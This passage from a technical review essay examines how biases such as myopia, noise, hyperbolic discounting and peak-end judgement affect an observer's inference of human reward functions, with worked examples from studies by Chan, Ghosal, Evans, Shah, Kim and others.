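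### The short-sighted driver

Chan and colleagues also tested a driving task. A simulated driver tries to merge into the right-hand lane, which has two slower cars in it, while keeping close to a target speed. The driver plans a few steps ahead, takes the first step and then plans again. The observer knows how many steps ahead the driver plans and has to infer the weight on speed in the driver's reward function, choosing among four possible values.

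| Planning horizon | Log loss | Cosine similarity | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

An observer who gave all four weights equal probability would have a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. The observer therefore learned almost nothing from the seven-step driver. This driver merges between the two cars whatever the weight on speed. Drivers with shorter horizons also merge if the weight is low, but if it is high they try to overtake the front car and go off the road. The observer can infer from this mistake that the weight is high.

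The log losses are close to what one would expect if the observer could tell only whether the driver merged or overtook. If two of the four weights lead to merging and two to overtaking, the remaining uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.693. If three weights lead to one behaviour and one to the other, the average uncertainty is 0.75 × ln 3, or 0.824. These figures match the results for horizons of three and five steps.

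The other two columns come from a different method, which finds a single best-fitting set of weights. Cosine similarity measures how closely the inferred weights match the direction of the true ones, with 1 meaning an exact match. Chan and colleagues ran this test for only one true reward function and started the search at the true weights, so the 0.999 may partly reflect the starting point. The normalised return measures how well a car would drive with the inferred weights. It varies much less than the similarity and is highest for the five-step driver, so a better estimate of the weights didn't always mean better driving.

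Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so even the driver with the longest horizon plans only 0.7 seconds ahead. All three drivers are therefore short-sighted, and one who planned ten seconds ahead might behave differently from any of them.

### How much of the advantage comes from noise

The comparison in the random problems is less favourable to rationality than it sounds, because the perfectly rational person never makes a mistake. Their choices therefore show which option is better but not by how much. If a person errs at random, their choices also show the size of the difference, because mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. On the icy grid, a Boltzmann-rational person behaves differently when both rewards are 4 than when both are 1, although a perfectly rational person would behave the same way in both cases.

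The person whose only departure from rationality was Boltzmann noise did better than the rational person and ranked third among all the types. Real people make random errors whether or not they are biased, so a biased person's advantage over someone who never errs doesn't show that the bias would help in practice. A fairer test would compare two equally noisy people, one biased and one not, but Chan and colleagues don't report that comparison.

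The results give some evidence that bias can be informative without noise. The optimists and the people who underestimated their control made no random errors, yet they revealed more than the Boltzmann-rational person did. The drivers made no random errors either. The claim that irrationality helps reward inference therefore holds for some biases in some environments, but it is too strong as a general statement.

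Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when giving demonstrations. This might work for a task like the merge if people could keep to a planning horizon the observer knew. If they sometimes looked further ahead than instructed, the observer's model of them would be wrong again.

### Worse than ignoring the data

Chan and colleagues then gave the observer the wrong human model. The simulated people kept their biases, but the observer assumed that everyone was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The resulting errors were much larger than the differences between biases. In some cases the log loss was higher than if the observer had ignored the behaviour and kept the initial probabilities. The wrong model also made inference much worse in the driving task.

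A small example shows how watching someone can be worse than not watching. Suppose the late reward is equally likely to be 2 or 10, and a person with γ = 0.7 and β = 1 chooses once between it and a reward of 4 now.

| Observer | Average log loss after one choice |
|---|---|
| Ignores the choice | 0.693 |
| Assumes γ = 0.7 (correct) | 0.683 |
| Assumes γ = 0.95 | 1.73 |

The correct observer learns very little, because the person usually takes the early reward in both cases. The mistaken observer treats the same choice as strong evidence that the late reward is only 2. If the late reward is 10, one early choice reduces the probability this observer assigns to the true value from 50% to 2.5%. More data makes this worse, and after ten choices the mistaken observer's average log loss is about 16.

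Chan and colleagues fix β at 10 in this comparison, so part of the damage may come from overconfidence rather than from leaving the bias out of the model. Ghosal and colleagues provide a way to separate these two causes by letting the observer choose a better β while still ignoring the bias.

### Fitting β on tasks with known rewards

Ghosal and colleagues used ten-by-ten grids with tiles of four colours. A reward function assigns a number to each colour, and the observer considers 1,000 of these functions. The simulated people choose with β = 1, but they calculate the value of their options in a biased way. Three observers try to learn from them:

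- The default observer assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.
- The fitted observer makes the same assumption but first estimates β from five demonstrations for each of four known reward functions.
- The oracle knows exactly how the person is biased.

Each observer then sees five new demonstrations for an unknown reward function. The fitting works well when people are Boltzmann-rational, with an average error of about 0.05 in β.

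Fitting is useful mainly because it prevents the observer from setting β too high. Suppose A is better than B by 1, but the observer considers it equally likely that B is better by 1. A person with β = 1 who chooses between them twice has a 7% chance of picking B both times.

| Assumed β | Probability of the truth after two correct choices | Probability of the truth after two mistakes | Average log loss |
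|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% | 0.65 |
| 1 (correct) | 88% | 12% | 0.49 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 2 in a billion | 1.72 |

If β is ten times too low, the observer still does slightly better than the 0.69 that comes from ignoring the choices. If β is ten times too high, the occasional pair of mistakes worsens the observer's score by more than all the correct choices improve it.

A low β is also fairly safe when the person makes no mistakes, because the true reward function gives the chosen option the highest probability whatever β is. Ghosal and colleagues make the stronger claim that the true reward function is always among those that fit best in this case, but their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. With it included, a reward function that exaggerates the advantage of the chosen option would fit even better. The omission doesn't affect their practical advice to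 err on the low side when β is uncertain.

They checked this advice on short-sighted demonstrators. Lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 brought the default observer closer to the other two, while raising it to 5 left it further behind. For people without a bias, underestimating β did increase the error in the reward numbers, but it hardly affected regret.

### Myopia, peaks and optimism

For short-sighted demonstrators, Ghosal and colleagues found that the fitted observer had lower regret than the default one. But at γ = 0.1 it still did worse than the oracle, even though a Boltzmann-rational model could reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly and the fitted β hardly varied from one reward function to another. It did worse because nearly all the candidate reward functions fitted equally well. One likely reason is that the best-fitting β was close to zero, where the model predicts nearly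 random choices whatever the reward function.

Fitting also helped with extremal bias. The fitted observer did about as well as the oracle at bias strengths where some candidate reward functions explained the behaviour much better than others, and worse where all the candidates explained it about equally well. The fitted β was most consistent across reward functions at some of the strengths where fitting worked less well, so its consistency doesn't show whether the inferred reward is right.

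Fitting β did not help with optimism. As people became more optimistic or more pessimistic, regret rose for both the default and the fitted observer. In the most extreme cases, no candidate reward function could make a Boltzmann-rational person behave the same way. The best β also varied with the reward function, so a value the observer estimated on one task was a poor guide to the next.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with myopia and extremal bias at once, setting both γ and α to 0.5:

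| Observer | Normalised regret | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Default β | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Fitted β | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Oracle | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The default observer lost 37% of the achievable reward. Fitting a single number closed about four fifths of the gap between the default observer and the oracle. The remaining difference between the fitted observer and the oracle is smaller than either standard error, so this experiment can't show whether knowing the exact biases helps further.

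This seems to contradict the earlier example, in which no β could correct the inferred order of 4 now and 10 later. The results probably differ because each colour appears at many distances from the person, so even someone who considers only the next step or two shows which colours they prefer. Myopia then mostly makes people look less reliable than they are, which a lower β can correct. In the earlier example, one reward always came late, so the bias always counted against it. A grid on which one colour appeared only at the end of long paths would be a harder test.

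Ghosal and colleagues found similar improvements for myopia and extremal bias in a driving simulator, where the observer had to learn which of three lanes the driver preferred and how much they minded crashing. A single β still treats all of a person's choices as equally unreliable, so Horter and colleagues set β separately for each label.

### What short-sighted comparisons leave out

An observer who knows the bias exactly can still fail if the person's choices contain too little information. Ghosal and colleagues simulated short-sighted people comparing pairs of finished clips. The observer who knew the bias recovered the reward function well only over a narrower range of γ than it had with demonstrations. Within that range, fitting β worked much better than using the default value.

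Suppose two clips last 25 steps each and are identical for the first five. In each of the remaining 20 steps, clip A is better by 0.5, which gives it a total advantage of 10. A person with β = 1 who adds up the rewards would choose A more than 99.99% of the time. If the person discounts with γ = 0.5, the advantage they perceive is

0.5 × (0.5⁵ + 0.5⁶ + … + 0.5²⁴) ≈ 0.03

and they choose A only 50.8% of the time. An oracle knows that a small preference for A implies a large difference in reward. But it first has to detect the preference, and it would need about 16,000 comparisons of these clips before a share of 50.8% was two standard errors away from an even split.

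Demonstrations don't lose information in the same way, because the person makes a new choice at every step. A tile that was ten steps away eventually becomes the next tile, and the person's reaction to it then gets full weight. In a comparison, the person makes one choice about the whole clip, so the later steps always get less weight. Showing short clips or starting them at different moments could recover some of the lost information.

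*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* recommends inferring the reward with the same discount factor γ that the rater used, but points out that nobody can observe a rater's γ.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested a third kind of feedback, in which the person watches a planned path and chooses when the robot should stop. With this kind of feedback, fitting β made little difference for short-sighted people.

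### Seven people on a coloured grid

To see whether fitting helps with real mistakes, Ghosal and colleagues recruited seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. The researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested the inference on the fifth, which gave 35 trials in all.

The demonstrations were deliberately difficult. The game ran at six steps per second, and if the player didn't press a key in time, the marker kept sliding in its last direction. When comparing paths, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour.

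| Feedback | p-value for fitted β against default β |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | 0.34 |
| Observer chooses which to ask for | 0.0001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if fitting had no effect. Fitting helped with demonstrations but had no clear effect on comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the observer could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison, and the simulations suggest why. The observer learns more from demonstrations when people choose reliably, but more from a comparison between two well-chosen paths when they choose unreliably, because a demonstrator has many more options and most of them reveal little about the reward. An observer who assumes the same β for both may therefore keep asking for demonstrations from people who are bad at giving them.

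The study provides little evidence about myopia or extremal bias. The time pressure probably caused slips of the finger more than systematic errors of judgement. The step counts made it easy to add up the rewards in a path, so people had little reason to judge it by its best moment. Because nobody knew the participants' biases, the study couldn't include an oracle to show how much better a correct model would have done. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so they are not independent tests.

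Fitting β requires people to pursue a reward function that the researchers choose. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult outside a game.

### How exact the bias model has to be

Chan and colleagues tested observers who knew the type of bias but not its strength. In many cases, these observers still did much better than ones who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Two other observers knew that the person was short-sighted but were wrong about how. One assumed a low γ when the person stopped planning after a fixed number of steps, and the other made the opposite mistake. Both did significantly better than the Boltzmann observer.

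These results are encouraging, but the comparison was again with an observer who expected people to be Boltzmann-rational. Doing better than that observer doesn't guarantee a good decision, as the choice between 4 now and 10 in five steps shows. The person in this table has γ = 0.7 and β = 1. Each observer knows the early reward and β, and the machine acts with the true γ of 0.95.

| What the observer assumes about the person | Inferred late reward (true value 10) | Machine's choice |
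|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.95 | 2.2 | Takes the early reward |
| γ = 0.8 | 5.1 | Takes the early reward |
| γ = 0.75 | 7.1 | Waits |
| γ = 0.6 | 21.6 | Waits |
| Weight of 1/(1 + t) | 10.1 | Waits |
| γ = 0.95, but stops planning after 10 steps | 2.2 | Takes the early reward |

Assuming γ = 0.8 brings the inferred reward much closer to the truth but leaves it just below 5.17, the value at which waiting becomes worthwhile. The hyperbolic model has the wrong form, and its estimate is almost exactly right only because the two discount curves happen to cross near a delay of five steps. At a delay of 20 steps, an observer using this model would infer a reward of 0.2. The observer who assumes a ten-step horizon also correctly recognises that the person is short-sighted, but this does not improve the estimate because the late reward lies inside that horizon.

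Correctly identifying the bias as hyperbolic discounting may not be enough to infer the reward function, because a hyperbolic discounter could be any of the three kinds of planner that Skalse and Abate define: naive, sophisticated or resolute.

A more accurate model can also perform worse if the observer has to learn other things at the same time. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) simulates people pursuing a distant goal, such as recovering through daily physical therapy, while a smaller, nearer reward tempts them. At each step, an app can send a message that makes the person temporarily more patient. The people discount hyperbolically, weighting a reward at delay t by 1/(1 + kt), and the app is given k.

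When the app also knew how the person's actions led from one state to the next, it did as well with the hyperbolic model as with complete knowledge of the person. When it had to learn this from experience, it did better with a simpler model that had a constant γ of 1/(1 + k), even though the hyperbolic model predicted more accurately how much the person valued their options. The hyperbolic model's remaining errors more often led the app to stay silent when the person needed help.

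The simpler model works because it overestimates how short-sighted the person is, which is the safer error here. Its weights match the hyperbolic ones at a delay of one step and are lower at longer delays. With k = 1, a reward five steps away has a weight of 1/6 for the person and only 1/32 in the model. The app therefore sends some unnecessary messages, which Moore and colleagues count as less harmful than missing a moment when the person needs one. They prove that, in a simplified setting with predictable transitions, an app that uses this γ never misses a necessary message if it also assumes that its messages are as effective as possible.

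That advantage doesn't carry over to reward inference. An observer who used this γ to explain the same person's choices would infer a late reward of 53 instead of 10, because the larger reward would have to make up for a weight that is more than five times too low. Moore and colleagues leave open whether some constant γ would be good enough for inverse reinforcement learning. Their simulations also leave out preference reversals, one of the main reasons for using a hyperbolic model.

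With real people, a better human model may change the inferred reward much less than the simulations suggest. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. Their human model assumes that people look further ahead in some situations than in others. On new episodes, it predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers', compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard model that assumes no limit on how far ahead people plan.

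The two human models nevertheless led to similar rewards, with average correlations of about 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers. When Kim and colleagues trained the same model twice, the correlations between the two runs were about 0.80 to 0.85 for the pedestrians and 0.83 to 0.88 for the drivers. Changing the human model therefore altered the inferred reward only a little more than repeating the training did. One possible reason is that their model still estimates the value of what lies beyond the planning horizon, so it describes people who plan for the distant future less carefully rather than ignore it. Since nobody knows the participants' true rewards, the study also can't show which inferred reward is closer to the truth. Better prediction isn't enough to show this, because a program that copied people's actions without inferring any reward predicted them better than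 either model.

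## Inferring the bias and the reward together

An observer who doesn't know how a person is biased can try to infer the bias along with the reward. Mindermann and Armstrong proved that any reward function fits any behaviour under some planner, so behaviour alone can't determine both. Each method therefore adds an assumption about the person, the reward or the data, and it can work on real people only if that assumption roughly holds.

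### One route, three explanations

Evans and colleagues assume the person belongs to a known family of planners. These planners differ in their reward for each outcome, their beliefs about the world, their level of noise, their discount strength k and their type, which can be non-discounting, naive hyperbolic or sophisticated hyperbolic. All values within fixed limits start out equally likely, and the observer uses the person's route to update all the unknowns at once. The rationality parameter can't be negative, so the family excludes people who reliably pursue the opposite of what they want.

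In one example, Alice heads for the vegetarian cafe but gives in at a donut shop on the way. In the model, each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be tempting at the door and unpleasant afterwards.

Suppose a donut gives 10 on arrival and −8 one step later, and the cafe gives x at each of those moments. One donut shop is two steps from Alice's starting point. The other is three steps away on the route to the cafe, which is two steps further on. If Alice is naive and k = 1, her options at the start are worth

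nearer donut shop: 10/3 − 8/4 = 1.33

cafe: x/6 + x/7 = 0.31x

so she sets off for the cafe only if x is above 4.3. At the door of the second donut shop, the values are

donut: 10 − 8/2 = 6

cafe: x/3 + x/4 = 0.58x

so she gives in only if x is below 10.3. An observer who knows the donut's rewards can infer that the cafe's total is between 8.6 and 20.6, well above the donut's total of 2. The model of Evans and colleagues leads to the same kind of conclusion. If Alice is naive, she likes the cafe better, but not so much better that she can resist a donut.

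If the observer isn't sure what Alice knows, or whether the two donut shops are equally good, the same route has other explanations, and she would need different help under each one.

| Explanation | What would be true of Alice | What a machine should do |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation | She prefers the cafe but gives in at the door | Suggest a route that avoids the donut shop |
| Ignorance | She wants a donut and doesn't know that the nearer shop is open | Tell her about the nearer shop |
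| Liking | She prefers the donuts at the second shop | Take her there |

Temptation explains Alice's route only if the cafe's value falls between two limits, while the other explanations require only that she prefer a donut. The observer's initial belief is spread over the whole range of rewards, so an explanation that works only in a narrow part of that range gets less support. Temptation therefore ranked below ignorance and liking in the model's results for this route.

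Repeated choices can change the inference. In another test, someone visits the donut shop twice and the cafe once, taking a long detour to the cafe that avoids the donuts. The model gave a 59% probability that this person prefers the cafe. That probability rose when Evans and colleagues assigned heavy noise a lower prior probability. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

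### Comparing the model with human judges

The people in these examples are invented, so they have no true preferences to recover. Evans and colleagues instead asked human subjects to interpret the same routes, because people have a lot of practice working out what others want.

In the first experiment, 120 subjects saw earlier trips that suggested a liking for the cafe and then rated four explanations. They rated giving in to temptation highest as an explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation highest for the detour taken by Beth, the sophisticated planner. In the second experiment, subjects saw no earlier trips and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. One subject wrote that Alice "did not know there was a closer location". The subjects' three leading explanations were the same as the model's.

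In the third experiment, 50 subjects saw the two donut trips and the detour to the cafe, and 54% inferred a preference for the cafe. Evans and colleagues report this as a majority that agrees with the model's 59%, with a 95% margin of error of 7 percentage points. But 7 points is one standard error for a sample of 50, and the 95% margin is about 14, so the result is compatible with an even split. It still suggests that people don't simply count visits, since most would then have chosen the donut shop.

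Agreement with human judges is also weaker evidence than recovering a known reward, because the judges and the model could make the same mistake. The method depends on the family including the way the person really plans. That may be roughly true for somebody choosing lunch. But the family doesn't include someone who judges a meal by its best mouthful, so the model would have to explain that person's choices by noise, false beliefs or different tastes.

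### Holding today's reward fixed

Knowing the correct family of planners isn't enough to infer the bias if the reward function can be anything. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) considers people who foresee their own present bias. These people apply a present-bias factor b once to everything after today, as well as an ordinary discount factor γ. The paper proves that for any b and γ, some reward function reproduces their choices exactly.

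One way to tell whether people are looking ahead is to find something that affects their future rewards but not today's. An example is the price of rival brands of margarine. Shoppers tend to stick with the brand they bought last, so someone who looks ahead will consider what other brands are likely to cost before getting used to a new one. But a rival's price doesn't change how good it is to buy this brand today at its own price. If the rival's price affects the choice between this brand and no margarine at all, the shopper must be thinking about the future.

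Suppose an action has the same reward today in two situations, but leads tomorrow to offer A in the first and offer B in the second. The person accepts offer A 88% of the time and offer B 50% of the time. With β = 1, A is worth 2 and B is worth 0. In the economists' version of the model, the random influences on a choice are part of its payoff, so having the choice is itself worth something:

value of facing A = ln(1 + e²) = 2.13

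value of facing B = ln(1 + 1) = 0.69

If the person takes the action 67% of the time when it leads to A and 50% of the time when it leads to B, the log-odds differ by 0.71. The weight on tomorrow must then be 0.71 / (2.13 − 0.69), or about 0.5.

This weight is the product b · γ, so it could belong to a person with b = 0.5 and γ = 1, who has strong present bias and is otherwise patient, or to one with b = 1 and γ = 0.5, who is impatient but consistent. The first person gives the day after tomorrow a weight of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.25, so a third day of data can in principle tell them apart. Abbring and colleagues prove that, except in some special cases, two restrictions of this kind leave only a finite number of possible pairs of b and γ. In practice, the data determine the product precisely but the separate factors poorly, because changing either factor has nearly the same effect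 on the predicted choices. The researchers suggest looking directly for preference reversals, or for people who restrict their own later options without any immediate benefit, as Beth does when she takes the detour.

Store records can supply the prices but can't show that rival brands' prices have no effect on today's reward. The assumption fails if a shopper enjoys a bargain more when other brands are expensive. The method also assumes that people judge the odds correctly, which rules out the false beliefs in the restaurant example. An earlier analysis of the same margarine purchases, which did not model present bias, estimated γ at 0.41 per week. At that rate, a reward four weeks away keeps about 3% of its value. It is hard to believe that anyone would, on reflection, value next month so little, and the estimate may mostly reflect how little thought people give to buying margarine.

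### A neural network as the planner

To avoid listing the possible biases, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to plan. The network takes a map and a set of rewards and outputs a policy. It is a value iteration network, which performs ten approximate Bellman updates, but training can change the numbers inside the update, so the network can learn to imitate a biased planner. The same training procedure can adjust either the planner or the rewards, holding the other fixed, until the network's policies match the person's.

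Algorithm 1 uses tasks with known rewards:

1. Train the planner on tasks where the observer knows both the rewards and the person's policy.
2. Hold the planner fixed and infer the rewards for the remaining tasks.

Algorithm 2 has no known rewards and assumes that the person is close to optimal:

1. Simulate an optimal planner on random tasks and train the network to imitate it.
2. Use this network to make a first estimate of the person's rewards.
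3. Adjust the planner and the rewards together until they reproduce the person's policies.

Both algorithms also assume that the person plans the same way in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

The experiments tested the algorithms on random 14-by-14 grids with seven reward squares each. The simulated people either had no bias or were naive, sophisticated, myopic, or overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each of these six types came with and without Boltzmann noise, making 12 kinds of simulated person. For each kind, the observer had 8,000 demonstrations, and Algorithm 1 used 7,000 of them, with their rewards, to train the planner. Each demonstration was a full policy, showing what the person would do from every square.

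For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational planner, then inferred rewards without adapting the network to the person. They also tried an exact planner that assumed optimality. The table shows the percentage of achievable true reward a machine obtained by acting on the inferred rewards. Rows that cover five biases show the average of the results for each bias.

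| Simulated people | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes Boltzmann | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Exact planner, assumes optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 kinds | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Five biases, no noise | 86.4 | 74.8 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 95.3 |
| Five biases, with noise | 55.1 | 83.6 | 92.7 | 84.7 | 56.0 |
| Myopia, no noise | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Myopia, with noise | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |

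On average, both algorithms did better than either fixed assumption. But for biased people without noise, they did no better than the same network under the assumption of optimality. With noise, Algorithm 2 was only about a point better than the Boltzmann assumption. Its main benefit was therefore that it did about as well as the better assumption without information about which one applied.

Algorithm 1 gained much more, mainly on noisy hyperbolic discounters. It obtained 98.5% of the achievable reward for naive discounters and 98.8% for sophisticated ones, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% under the Boltzmann assumption. This is good evidence that learning a bias from known rewards can help, at least in simulation.

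The network was a large source of error. On an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner led to 98.1% of the achievable reward and the learned planner to about 87%. The exact planner also did better on each of the five noise-free biases, even though its assumption of optimality was wrong for all of them. But it failed badly on some noisy demonstrators, obtaining under 9% for those whose only fault was Boltzmann noise.

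When Shah and colleagues left out the near-optimal start of Algorithm 2, its score fell to 2.6% for each of the 12 kinds of demonstrator, which suggests that the inferred rewards no longer depended on the behaviour. Although these rewards were almost useless, this version was the best at predicting what an optimal demonstrator would do on new grids with the same rewards and different walls. It predicted 72.4% of the moves, compared with 63.6% for the version with the near-optimal start. The exact planner inferred nearly perfect rewards but predicted the fewest moves, 25.7%, partly because several moves are often equally good.

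### Why short-sighted demonstrators gained little

For myopic demonstrators without noise, the learned planners scored 81.0% and 82.6%, slightly below the 82.8% for assuming optimality. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works well without noise because a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square shows the observer where it is. A myopic demonstrator, however, plans only a few steps ahead and often settles for a smaller reward nearby.

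The observer can still locate the distant reward, because the policy includes what the person would do from the squares around it. But the policy doesn't include a direct choice between the two rewards. Suppose a reward of 3 and a reward of 9 are twelve steps apart, and the person looks five steps ahead. No square is within five steps of both, so if those are the only rewards, the person goes to whichever one is in range. They would do the same if the 9 were a 2. Even with a perfect model of the person's planning, the observer couldn't tell which reward to pursue.

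Noise can provide some of this evidence, because someone close to the 9 would stray from the path less often than someone close to the 3. This may be why both algorithms scored above 90% for noisy myopic people.

The network's limits may also have contributed. Ten rounds of the update let it plan only about ten steps ahead, which is somewhat short-sighted on a grid where walls can make paths much longer. If the supposedly optimal network already gave too little weight to distant rewards, training it on myopic people would have changed it less.

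### When the reward is known and the bias is not

The first step of Algorithm 1 works only if behaviour on tasks with known rewards reveals the bias. Two 2025 studies test this part of the problem separately.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models the bias as a fading memory. A simulated person sees an object in one room and must then walk to the matching arm of a T-shaped maze. The observer knows the maze, the goal and the general form of the forgetting, but not its rate. The method accurately estimated the rate within 100 steps of behaviour and tracked the person's false beliefs along the way. Knowing the goal is essential here, because a wrong turn must then be due to forgetting or noise. If the goal were unknown, the turn could also mean that the person preferred the other arm.

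The result is less encouraging for biases of attention. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers, each making 125 trips on small grids with traffic cones, ice and parked cars. Each driver decides which objects to think about, then plans as if the others weren't there. The observer knows all the rewards and infers how strongly each driver tends to notice or ignore each kind of object.

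Biases with serious consequences were harder to identify. The estimates were better for cones, where the penalty for a collision is 10, than for parked cars, where it is 100. When the penalty for overlooking an object is very large, the benefit of attending to it outweighs the driver's bias, so drivers with different biases behave alike. Known rewards are therefore most useful on tasks where the bias visibly changes behavior. An observer who collects only high-stakes tasks might miss a bias that affects everyday choices.

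### Going straight from behaviour to reward

*Supervised Reward Inference* starts from the same kind of data as Algorithm 1 but doesn't learn a planner. It trains a neural network to predict rewards directly from behaviour by minimising the average of

(predicted reward − true reward)²

over tasks with known rewards. On the grids of Shah and colleagues, with 5,000 training tasks, this method came close to the maximum score for every kind of demonstrator and matched or beat Algorithm 1 in every case. The near-maximum score for myopic people suggests that much of the earlier loss came from the learned planner, and that their full policies contained more information about the rewards than Algorithm 1 could use.

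The method also worked when the demonstrations weren't attempts at the task. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a target, but the demonstrations only reached towards the target without touching the object. A machine trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward, while standard imitation methods made no progress. The method can therefore handle people who point at things instead of fetching them, as long as the training data include people who point.

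According to a theorem in the paper, the prediction becomes the average true reward among tasks where people behaved the same way, given unlimited training data and a flexible enough network. Suppose the late reward is 2 in half the training tasks and 10 in the other half. In each task, a person with γ = 0.7 and β = 1 chooses once between 4 now and the late reward, which is five steps away. If the person takes the 4, the best prediction for the late reward is 5.9. With the true γ of 0.95, a reward of 5.9 in five steps is worth 4.5 now, so the machine waits. If the late reward were 2 in three quarters of the training tasks, the prediction after the same choice would be 3.9, and the machine would take the 4.

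This approach avoids the impossibility result because the training data include the reward that goes with each behaviour. But the people, their biases and the mix of rewards must be the same in training as in use. Researchers can collect the training data by assigning goals to volunteers, but people may pursue their own goals differently.

The amount of data required is another obstacle. In a harder test, the robot arm's demonstrations circled a point on the wrong side of the workspace. With 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task, the machine covered 93% of the distance on a simple reaching task and 78% on an object-moving task. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task, the figures were 50% and 2%. Where the labelled states didn't cover the situations the machine later explored, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that the machine exploited. By comparison,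 Ghosal and colleagues fitted β with only four known reward functions.

### Planning limits in real people

Large records of real behaviour exist. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning, a system inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. According to Kim and colleagues, a version of that system that looked ten steps ahead predicted routes at least as well as one with no limit. But such records don't include the travellers' true rewards, so they can't supply the training data that Algorithm 1 needs.

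Kim and colleagues infer a reward and a planning limit together from their pedestrian and driver data. Their method first learns one reward function and several policies that optimize it, each with a different planning depth. The depths are 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps for pedestrians and 12 to 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) for drivers. A second network then learns how to weight the policies in each situation. The table adds two intermediate versions to the earlier comparison of how many actions the models predicted correctly on new episodes.

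| Planning limit | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies within an episode | 64.7% | 71.8% |

Adding a single fixed limit accounts for most of the improvement for pedestrians, while for drivers, letting the limit vary mattered more. Some of the improvement from adding the fixed limit may instead come from dropping a shaping term, which the standard method includes and the versions with a limit leave out.

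Kim and colleagues compared the inferred depth with questionnaires to test whether it describes something real about people. Among pedestrians, depth varied less for more anxious people, with a correlation of −0.30, but this was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for task performance. Among drivers, the change in depth near another car correlated with impulsiveness at 0.42 after the same adjustment. However, this change in depth reproduced poorly when they retrained the model, so the evidence that it measures a stable trait is weak.

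The method assumes that everyone has the same reward function and plans roughly rationally within some limit. The first assumption is doubtful for real pedestrians. Someone who is more afraid of being hit may wait longer at the kerb, and a model that gives everyone the same fear of collisions can explain this only by a different planning depth or by noise. This would mistake a preference for a limit on planning, the reverse of the usual error.

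Kim and colleagues propose changing a person's foresight directly, for example by putting them under time pressure. If the inferred depth of foresight fell while the reward function, inferred separately under each condition, stayed the same, that would be evidence that the method can distinguish foresight from reward.

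## What people do when they judge and demonstrate

A simulated person has whatever bias the experimenter chose. Psychologists and economists have measured how real people weigh intense moments and delayed rewards, and the patterns differ from the simulated ones in ways that matter for reward inference. People who compare clips of a machine's behaviour also consider what will happen after the clip ends, which few of the simulations included.

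### Choosing more pain

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they kept the other hand in for 60 seconds at 14 °C and then for 30 more while the water slowly warmed to about 15 °C, which most students still found unpleasant. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one, even though choosing the short one would have minimised their pain.

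During both trials, the students turned a dial to report their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the average reading was about 8.4 in both trials, and in the long trial it then fell by 2.65. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, whose discomfort hardly fell, five chose the long trial and six the short one. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so the dial did not cause the effect.

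An observer who assumes that people add up rewards would conclude from these choices that the extra 30 seconds in cold water had a positive reward. The long trial contains everything in the short one, so the two totals can differ only by the reward for those 30 seconds. If the observer treats the 32 choices as repeated choices by one person with β = 1, that reward is ln(22/10), or +0.79. Any other positive β also gives a positive number, so a machine that acted on this inference would keep people's hands in the cold water for longer.

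Adding up the dial readings for each second avoids this error. If discomfort fell steadily during the extra half minute, the long trial totals about 210 points more discomfort. Moment-to-moment ratings therefore preserve information that a single overall judgement loses, but they take much more work to collect. In *PREFAB*, Moon, Melhart and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this work for people labelling their own emotions while watching recordings of themselves playing games. Their tool predicts where the emotion changes sharply, asks for labels only there and fills in the rest. In a study with 25 people, it reduced mental workload without lowering the quality of the labels. Moon and colleagues did not use the labels to infer rewards.

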